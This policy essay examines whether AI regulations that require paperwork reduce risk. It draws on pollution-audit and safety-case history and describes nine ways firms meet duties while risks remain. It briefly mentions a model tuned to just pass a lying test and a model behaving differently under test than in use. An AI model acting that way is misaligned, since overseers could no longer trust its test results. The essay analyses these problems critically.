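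Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the grant that funded the research, puts the reductions at 30% more than those of plants without the duty. Coglianese and Nash give the difference as nearly 60,000 pounds. This is a large effect for laws that required only paperwork. Plants with the duty were also more likely to change their processes to create less pollution.

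Stavins and Miller don't give a figure for how long the effect lasted, which matters because a plant probably makes its cheapest savings first. The laws also combined planning with public progress reports, so planning may not have caused the whole effect.

A bigger doubt is whether the data are reliable, because plants report their own releases and don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount of it. In an example from Stavins and Miller, a plant reports releasing 500 pounds each of two chemicals one year, and 495 pounds of only one of them the next. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495. But if the plant had only cut its use of the second chemical to just below the threshold and still released 500 pounds of it, the true total would be 995.

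Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this kind of non-reporting could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. This upper bound assumes that plants kept releasing the unreported chemicals at the old level indefinitely. Non-reporting would overturn the earlier result only if plants with a planning duty fell below the thresholds more often than other plants did. Stronger oversight can also distort the figures, since closer monitoring may raise or lower reported releases depending on whether regulators can verify them (*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*).

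Disclosure without planning achieved less in chlorine manufacturing, the one industry that Stavins and Miller studied closely. Chlorine plants that had to report to the federal inventory were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology, or to close if they used an older, dirtier process. Regulating chlorine buyers, such as paper mills, had more effect because it reduced demand and pushed the dirtiest plants to shut down.

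Coglianese and Nash also found that strategies aimed at companies' management had effects ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent. In a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements came before the programme began, so they should not be credited to it. For the same reason, SB 53 should not be credited with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is older than the law.

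The theory behind these laws only partly supports using them for AI. Stavins and Miller conclude that planning duties are most useful when officials can't easily measure the risk but can easily measure the planning, and when more planning reduces the risk. Many AI harms are hard to measure, but so is planning effort, now that a language model can write a plausible assessment in minutes. Whether more planning reduces the risk depends on what the plan reveals and how much it would cost to act on it.

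The reporting thresholds closely resemble California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with slightly less computation, the law would cover fewer models without any reduction in danger. AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, which recorded releases from large plants whether or not their state required them to plan. Without such a record, researchers could not repeat Bennear's comparison for AI laws.

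### Auditors whom the factory doesn't choose

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. The rules were strict on paper: auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois.

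In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
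| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | 45,000 rupees ($900); in the second year 35,000 to 52,500, depending on accuracy |
| Rechecks | None that the auditor expected | A random 20% of readings |

Engineers from independent colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks, to find the true pollution levels. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, ordinary auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers put 19% there.

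Low fees help to explain this. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees, far more than plants usually paid. Many auditors probably made up their readings without measuring anything.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in ordinary audits falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, while the engineers reported 14%.

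About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and many of them were still over the limit. Duflo and colleagues think those plants responded most because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants.

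A few control plants with very high readings account for part of this effect. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. The reforms also didn't increase participation, and roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system.

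The researchers introduced most of the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but its timing wasn't random.

The Gujarat results are a good reason to ask who would pick and pay the outside evaluators that Bommasani and colleagues want for AI developers. Gujarat already had certification, compulsory rotation and penalties for false reports, and its auditors still invented data. Illinois has fewer safeguards, since it doesn't license auditors or require developers to rotate them.

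Rechecking would be harder to copy in AI regulation. Two teams can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the results with a legal limit. A second AI auditor could repeat a test of how often a model breaks into a simulated network, or recalculate an employer's impact ratios from the original data. But two honest auditors can disagree about whether a company's safeguards are "adequate", so a different second opinion would not show that the first auditor lied.

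Random checks also work best when auditors have many clients. If each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invented one at each of 15 plants would have about a 96% chance of facing at least one recheck, compared with 20% for an AI auditor who invented one for a single client. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year of the experiment, far more than are likely to be able to audit a frontier developer.

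The experiment also depended on a regulator willing to act on what it learned. If Illinois officials don't act on bad audit reports, developers will have less reason to respond to those reports than the factories did.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case, much like a model report under the EU's Code of Practice, is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's Ministry of Defence required one for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. The aerospace company BAE Systems wrote it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

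The government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably escaped and caught fire on a very hot air duct next to a fuel tank. The danger came from design decisions made years apart, including the addition of air-to-air refuelling. He called the safety case the best opportunity to discover the danger and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

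The safety case listed the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft, but the ministry's project team rated it "tolerable". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards on its list open and about 30% without a classification, yet it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying for turning the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

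A single accident can't show how often safety cases fail, and investigators examined this safety case so thoroughly only because the aircraft crashed. Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion they had already reached.

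AI developers could easily make the same argument from past safety. If the risk has stayed constant, 30 years without a certain kind of accident rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above roughly 10%. For a company that has offered chatbots for four years without a catastrophe, the figure is about 53%. Its models also change every few months, so even those four years are weak evidence about the latest one.

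A language model is harder to inspect than a Nimrod but easier to test. Investigators could trace the fuel and the hot duct by examining drawings and other Nimrods, while no drawing of a language model shows which dangerous abilities it has. However, a developer can run a model through thousands of simulated attacks before release, whereas nobody could repeatedly crash Nimrods to find the cause.

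### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades, based on health inspections, for restaurants to display where customers can see them. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that grading had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Inspection scores also rose. The study became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that disclosure can make businesses safer.

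Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. The effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high at the start of the comparison.

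Suppose a county normally has 1,000 hospital admissions for food poisoning a year, and an outbreak raises the number to 1,250. The county introduces restaurant grades, which have no effect, and admissions return to 1,000 when the outbreak ends. Compared with a region that had no outbreak, the county seems to have cut illness by 20%. Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed how they graded restaurants, and found that illness had fallen there in the same way.

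The reanalysis removes the main evidence that the grades made people healthier, though a small improvement could still be hidden by normal variation in illness. The rise in inspection scores is a poor substitute for that evidence, because an inspector may be generous to a restaurant one point short of an A.

Researchers could correct the mistake because hospitals had recorded illnesses for years, in every county, for reasons unrelated to grading. No institution keeps similar records of how many good applicants hiring software wrongly rejects. New York's bias audits, like the inspection scores, measure only something related to the harm, so even a steady improvement in impact ratios wouldn't establish that employers were treating applicants better.

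Job applicants also have less power than diners, who can eat elsewhere if they see a C in a restaurant window. An applicant who finds an employer's poor bias audit results may still need the job.

Frontier AI laws could be misjudged in much the same way as the grades. If a new model caused a wave of cyberattacks, a legislature might respond with a reporting duty, and the attacks might subside once companies had fixed the weaknesses. The law would then appear to have worked even if no developer had changed anything because of it. A law could also appear to have failed, because companies that must report incidents for the first time will report more of them, even if the true number falls.

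## How firms can comply formally while risks remain, and which designs make that harder

The table sets the AI laws side by side. "None yet" means that the duty has not run long enough, or has not started.

| Law | Who decides that it applies | Who sets content and pass mark | Who reads and can test | What follows from a bad finding | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
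| Canada: government systems | The department | The Treasury Board sets the questions and scoring; no score bans a system | The public reads the results; experts review from Level II | More duties as the score rises | 22 published assessments by August 2024; nobody knows how many were due | None measured |
| US federal agencies | The agency, starting from a list of presumed uses | The budget office lists topics; the agency judges | A colleague outside the project; the public sees only an inventory | The agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless it gets a waiver | Under older duties, 15 of 20 inventories had gaps or errors | None measured |
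| New York City: hiring tools | The employer, through how it uses the score | The city prescribes ratios; no pass mark | An auditor the employer hires; the public | Nothing under this law | 14 of 267 employers with open New York jobs had posted an audit | None measured |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | The company | The Act listed headings; the company chose metrics | The attorney general, on request | The company reports discrimination to the attorney general | None: replaced before enforcement | None |
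| California: privacy assessments | The business | The rules list contents; the business weighs risk against benefit | The privacy agency or attorney general, on request | The business should limit the processing, by its own judgement | None yet: first submissions due in 2028 | None yet |
| EU: high-risk systems | The provider, which must register a claimed exception | The Act and later standards; the provider judges the remaining risk | National authorities; an outside body for some biometrics | The provider must reduce the risk or face fines | None yet: duties start in December 2027 | None yet |
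| China: public chatbots | The company at first; officials act against unfiled services | A national standard, with a 90% pass mark | Officials, who test the model themselves | No launch until officials are satisfied | 1,245 filings by October 2026; no published pass rate | Chinese models score higher on the standard's topics, for unproven reasons |
| EU: general-purpose models | The provider notifies; the Commission can designate | The Act and a voluntary code; the provider sets its risk tiers | The AI Office | Requests for information, fines or withdrawal from the market | 21 signatories; leading companies' data summaries are vague | None measured |
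| California's SB 53 | The developer, under computing and revenue thresholds | The developer | The public reads a redacted framework | The attorney general can sue if the developer breaks its own framework | Published frameworks and one disputed breach | None measured |
| Illinois: frontier audits | The developer; the state lists those that register | The developer | An auditor the developer hires | Possible fines, but nothing automatic | None yet: audits start in 2028 | None yet |

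In every row, the organisation makes at least the first decision about whether the law covers it. China is the only case where officials normally test the product before release.

### Nine ways to meet a duty and keep the risk

The easiest way for a firm to avoid a duty is to decide that it doesn't apply, as a New York employer can by giving a CV score no more weight than a recruiter's rating. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies are breaking it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes related ways to respond to rules that get stricter as risk rises. A firm can move a function to another organisation or country,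 replace a regulated practice with a similar unregulated one, or pass the risk to its customers. Some owners of models on Hugging Face did something like passing on the risk when they told European users that compliance was the users' responsibility, though the owners may have been legally right in some cases.

A firm that accepts the duty can choose a measure or data unlikely to reveal a problem. One New York audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

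An organization can fill in a form with stock text that doesn't answer the questions. Canada's employment department pasted the same paragraph about reducing its backlog under six different questions about harm. A language model could now reword the paragraph each time, which would make the repetition harder to spot.

Some commitments are too vague for a firm to break. Anthropic's framework for SB 53, for example, sets out risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power.

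A company can also reinterpret a promise once it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI called its own rule on safeguards "ambiguous" after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

A firm can also rewrite its promise and hope that few people compare the versions. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments in twelve developers' safety frameworks across twelve revisions. For each material change, such as a new threshold or a weaker obligation, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it. For example, a developer might change "we will hire outside testers" to "we may hire outside testers" and announce that it has "updated its approach to outside testing". This change is silent under Zhu's strict standard, because readers can't tell that the commitment got weaker, but not under the lenient standard, because the announcement mentions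 the subject.

Of the material changes, 64% were silent by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The percentages are provisional because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, including on Anthropic's own documents. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the results individually, and no one else coded them independently.

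Firms can get favorable audits by choosing a lenient auditor, even when the auditor is formally independent. The factories in Gujarat that picked and paid their own auditors got readings just under the legal limit. In New York, almost all the employers with audits from both 2023 and 2024 used the same auditor both years. They may have done so only for convenience, but an auditor who expects to be rehired has a reason to avoid unwelcome results.

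A firm that knows the test can tune its product to pass it. A Chinese company can train its chatbot on the question bank it wrote for its own filing. xAI set a limit of 50% on a lying test and later released a model that scored 49%, though the score alone doesn't prove that xAI tuned the model to meet the limit.

Finally, a firm can assess a product once and keep relying on the result after the product changes. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Gallagher. Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate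 documentation, which suggests Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

Yearly duties alone don't stop firms from complying formally while risks remain. Some of New York's 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audits. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) presents a simulated test environment for the same problem under continuous reporting, where a firm can exploit the auditor's schedule, manipulate the evidence or exploit its freedom to define the metric.

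### Gaming, uncertainty and lack of skill

The same poor document can come from a firm that is hiding something, one that doesn't understand the rule, or one that doesn't know how to run the test. A regulator that can't tell these firms apart may choose the wrong remedy. Detailed guidance helps a confused firm, but a dishonest one can use it to work out how little it can do. A heavy fine may deter the dishonest firm but lead the confused one to spend its money on lawyers instead of testing.

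The direction of errors can help show whether they are honest mistakes, which should sometimes hurt the firm that makes them. Ordinary auditors in Gujarat put far more plants just under the legal limit than the engineers who repeated their measurements did. Carelessness alone would not produce that pattern. Zhu found that developers' accounts failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments but only 52% of strengthened ones. If staff had simply overlooked some changes, they should have missed both kinds about equally often.

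More than half of New York's audits used the wrong comparison group. This mistake always raises the impact ratios, which makes the employer look better, but an auditor can make it innocently, so an error in the employer's favor doesn't prove intent.

Some rules are unclear even to people with legal training. In the AIReg-Bench experiment, legally trained reviewers scored the same excerpt for compliance with the EU's AI Act, and their scores ranged from the lowest to the highest. Worked examples and quick answers from the regulator would help, as would court rulings, though those take years.

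A firm without expertise may turn to an online compliance checker, a questionnaire that tells it which parts of the AI Act apply to it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found nine checkers that covered the Act's transparency duties, but only three that covered the fundamental rights assessment and three that covered registration. Many seem to stop at the point where a company would need to produce evidence. A small firm could answer every question honestly and learn that its system is high-risk without being told that it must register the system.

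Regulators can also lack skill, which higher fines for employers would not fix. When New York State auditors made test calls about hiring software to New York City's hotline, 75% never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper. The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

People with nothing to hide may also treat compliance as box-ticking. In a workshop described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), practitioners rated technical documentation, data governance and risk management as a lot of work for little benefit. They rated human oversight and telling users about the AI much more favourably. The difference seemed to depend on who benefited, since they saw the documentation as being for auditors and regulators. These are opinions from one workshop, and practitioners may underrate work whose benefits they never see.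 A regulator could still respond by telling firms what it found in their files and how it used the information.

*Null Compliance* discusses a harder case, "deliberate ignorance", in which a firm avoids measuring something because the result could be used against it. Guidance won't help, because the firm already understands the rule, and neither will a ban on false statements, because it hasn't made any. One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that authorities won't use a published audit against the firm that commissioned it. No federal body had offered one to New York employers when the study appeared. But a safe harbour could take evidence away from the people the audited tool harmed.

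### Seven design choices

The table grades the support for each choice. "Measured" means a study with a comparison group found a difference in how firms or auditors behaved. "Suggested" means experience with a real scheme supports the choice, but without such a comparison. "Only argued" means the only support is reasoning.

| Design choice | Support | Main cost | New evasion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
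| Public register of who is covered | Suggested | The state must define coverage and keep the list current | Staying just below the threshold, or not registering |
| Fixed format with numbers | Suggested | Harms outside the format get less attention | Repeating a test and publishing the best result |
| Pass mark | Suggested | Someone must decide how much harm is acceptable | Tuning to the test |
| Checks by someone the firm doesn't choose | Measured, for factory pollution | Fees, access to secrets and scarce experts | Limiting what the checker can see |
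| Liability for false statements | Only argued | Cautious documents written by lawyers | Publishing opinions and intentions instead of facts |
| Protected whistleblowers | Only argued | Mistaken reports and possible leaks | Arranging jobs so that few employees qualify |
| Reassessment after changes | Only argued | Repeated tests of products that change often | Calling a change minor, or leaving a flaw alone |

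A public register makes missing filings easier to notice. Users in China can look for a chatbot's filing number, so a missing one is suspicious. Unofficial lists are a poor substitute, as SB 53 shows. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, concluded that in practice the law would cover only OpenAI and xAI, because outside estimates of training computation put only three models, all from those two firms, above its threshold. But Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the law. A register should also include firms that claim an exemption, with their reasons, since otherwise it lists only firms that have already accepted the duty. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which can reduce the incentive to stay below it.

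A fixed format makes faults in audits easier to find. Researchers could find the faults in New York's audits because the law required numbers, but they couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool in 86% of the audits, or the type of job in 62%. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive, machine-readable files, a version number for each tool, and a ban on overwriting old audits. This would be cheap compared with the audits.

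A precise audit result can change when the audit is repeated. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that used US census survey data to recommend one of several methods for making a model fairer. When Tomar repeated an audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of data, the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time. An auditor who preferred one method could therefore rerun the audit until it recommended that method. A reporting format that requires the results of every run would make this harder.

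A pass mark can force a firm to change its system. The company in Hangzhou had to adjust its chatbot and try again because officials would not accept the first version, which no New York employer has to do. But a law that limited only the gap between groups could reward a firm for making its model worse for everyone. One method Tomar tested gives each group its own cut-off so that the model makes errors at similar rates for all of them. On average, it lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for the whole population and by just as much for the worst-served group. Limiting the loss of accuracy as well would catch most of these cases, because accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's in only 1.7% of the cases where the method narrowed a gap by race or sex.

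*Checks by someone the firm doesn't choose* have the best evidence of the seven designs. That evidence comes from the experiment in Gujarat, which tested random assignment together with other reforms, so random assignment alone might achieve less. Legislators have found it hard to pass even weaker versions. According to CSIS, New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California added it to SB 53 and then removed it. The EU's Code of Practice kept it, but lets a developer skip the outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer can't find a qualified expert. Both exceptions are reasonable, but a reluctant developer could use either as an excuse to avoid outside evaluation.

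Auditors' access to data matters as much as how they are selected. *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that New York had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, and assigning auditors at random would not have changed that.

*Liability for false statements.* SB 53 bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk, which should discourage developers from inventing tests. But many auditors in Gujarat made up readings even though they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Penalties deter few people if nobody checks the facts. Liability can also lead firms to keep honest work private. DLA Piper suggests that New York employers have outside lawyers conduct a "privileged" review of their audits, which opponents in a lawsuit generally can't demand to see. Such a review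 may lead an employer to fix its tool, but the public won't learn what was wrong.

Whistleblower protections are one of the few checks that don't depend on the document, because an employee may know that nobody ran the test a report describes. CSIS calls the protections highly effective and cheap, and says AI safety researchers commonly agree, but it offers no measurements. The protections are also easy to weaken. California narrowed its own through late amendments, as Winshell describes, and New York removed them from the RAISE Act.

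The Nimrod became dangerous through modifications made years apart, which is a good argument for requiring a new risk assessment after each one. But a firm and its critics can easily disagree about whether a product has changed enough to need new tests, as they did over Deep Think.

Changes to a developer's framework need tracking, as changes to its product do. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list every commitment it has altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic goes further for its voluntary policy by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision. For its legally required framework, it publishes a list of changes, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check whether the list is complete. A marked-up copy takes almost no effort to produce, but a developer could bury an important change among hundreds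 of trivial edits, so readers need the list as well.

### Precise rules and open rules

The hardest choice is how precise to make the duty. Critics could point to a clear breach of xAI's 50% limit on lying, but the limit also gave xAI a number to stay under. A framework that promises "adequate" safeguards avoids setting such a target, but leaves the attorney general very little to enforce.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated this choice with 80 firms that learned from experience which strategies worked best. A firm complied if the risk score for its conduct was at or below the legal limit, which started at 0.58. The paper counted a compliant firm as close to the edge if its score was within 0.045 of the limit, which initially meant a score between 0.535 and 0.58.

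When He made the rule clearer and easier for a computer to check, the share of firms close to the rule's limit rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and an index of harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202. He then randomised the audits and added a check that responded to signs of actual harm, without increasing the expected number of audits. The index fell to 0.177, mostly because of the added check. In a smaller set of runs with a third more audits but neither of these features, the index was 0.196.

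The simulation contains no data on real firms, and part of its result follows from its assumptions. It assumes that risky strategies near the limit are cheaper and that firms copy each other's profitable strategies more readily when the rule is clear. Even the best design only brought harm back down to about its level under the vague rule.

Uncertainty about a rule may make a firm more careful if someone else will interpret the rule, but much less so if the firm will. In the simulation, the regulator had a fixed limit, and some firms stayed well away from it because they were unsure where it was. Under SB 53, the developer writes the vague sentence and can decide what it meant when a dispute arises, so the simulation's result doesn't make SB 53's vagueness a good thing.

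A legislature can therefore combine the two approaches. It can set precise procedures, such as a fixed sample size and a requirement that firms register a threshold before testing, while keeping some of the test questions secret, as China does. It can also add a broader duty that applies when a firm meets the threshold but the harm continues. The invented lender that raised women's approval rate by giving them tiny loans would pass a test based on approvals, but a regulator could also compare the total amount it lent to women and men. A broader duty leaves firms less certain whether they have done enough, and enforcing it requires data on real harm, which regulators often don't have.

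A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, and no form of document corrects that.

### The case for weak documents

Defenders of these laws can accept most of the criticism and still think the documents are worth having. Zhu could count silent revisions only because developers publish their frameworks. Ziosi and the rest of the Carnegie group say that SB 53 is meant to produce this kind of evidence for later laws. One company's document can also put pressure on others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that if a developer publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, its competitors will find it harder to call such commitments impractical.

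A duty can also strengthen people inside the firm who already want to assess risks properly. The analyst at the invented lender proposed a trial that would have shown whether seasonal workers repay their loans. If the law required the lender to assess foreseeable harm, the analyst could ask the manager to put the refusal to fund it in writing, and a manager who had to sign that refusal might pay for the trial instead. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Engaged AI Governance* reports that practitioners engage better with a requirement when they understand its purpose, but this does not show that they can persuade managers to fund the work.

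The third benefit is legal exposure, because a company that has published a specific promise is easier to sue than one that has published nothing. AEI values the state laws partly for holding developers to safety commitments. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, agrees in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 makes developers accountable for their own commitments, but considers transparency insufficient.

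Of the three benefits, producing evidence has the most support, because outsiders have repeatedly found real faults in published documents. It also depends most on the details of the law. New York's tables of numbers made it possible to reanalyze 116 audits, while a private assessment in California may go unread unless an official asks for it. Fear of lawsuits can undermine the other two benefits by giving companies reason to publish less and to discourage their analysts from writing things down.
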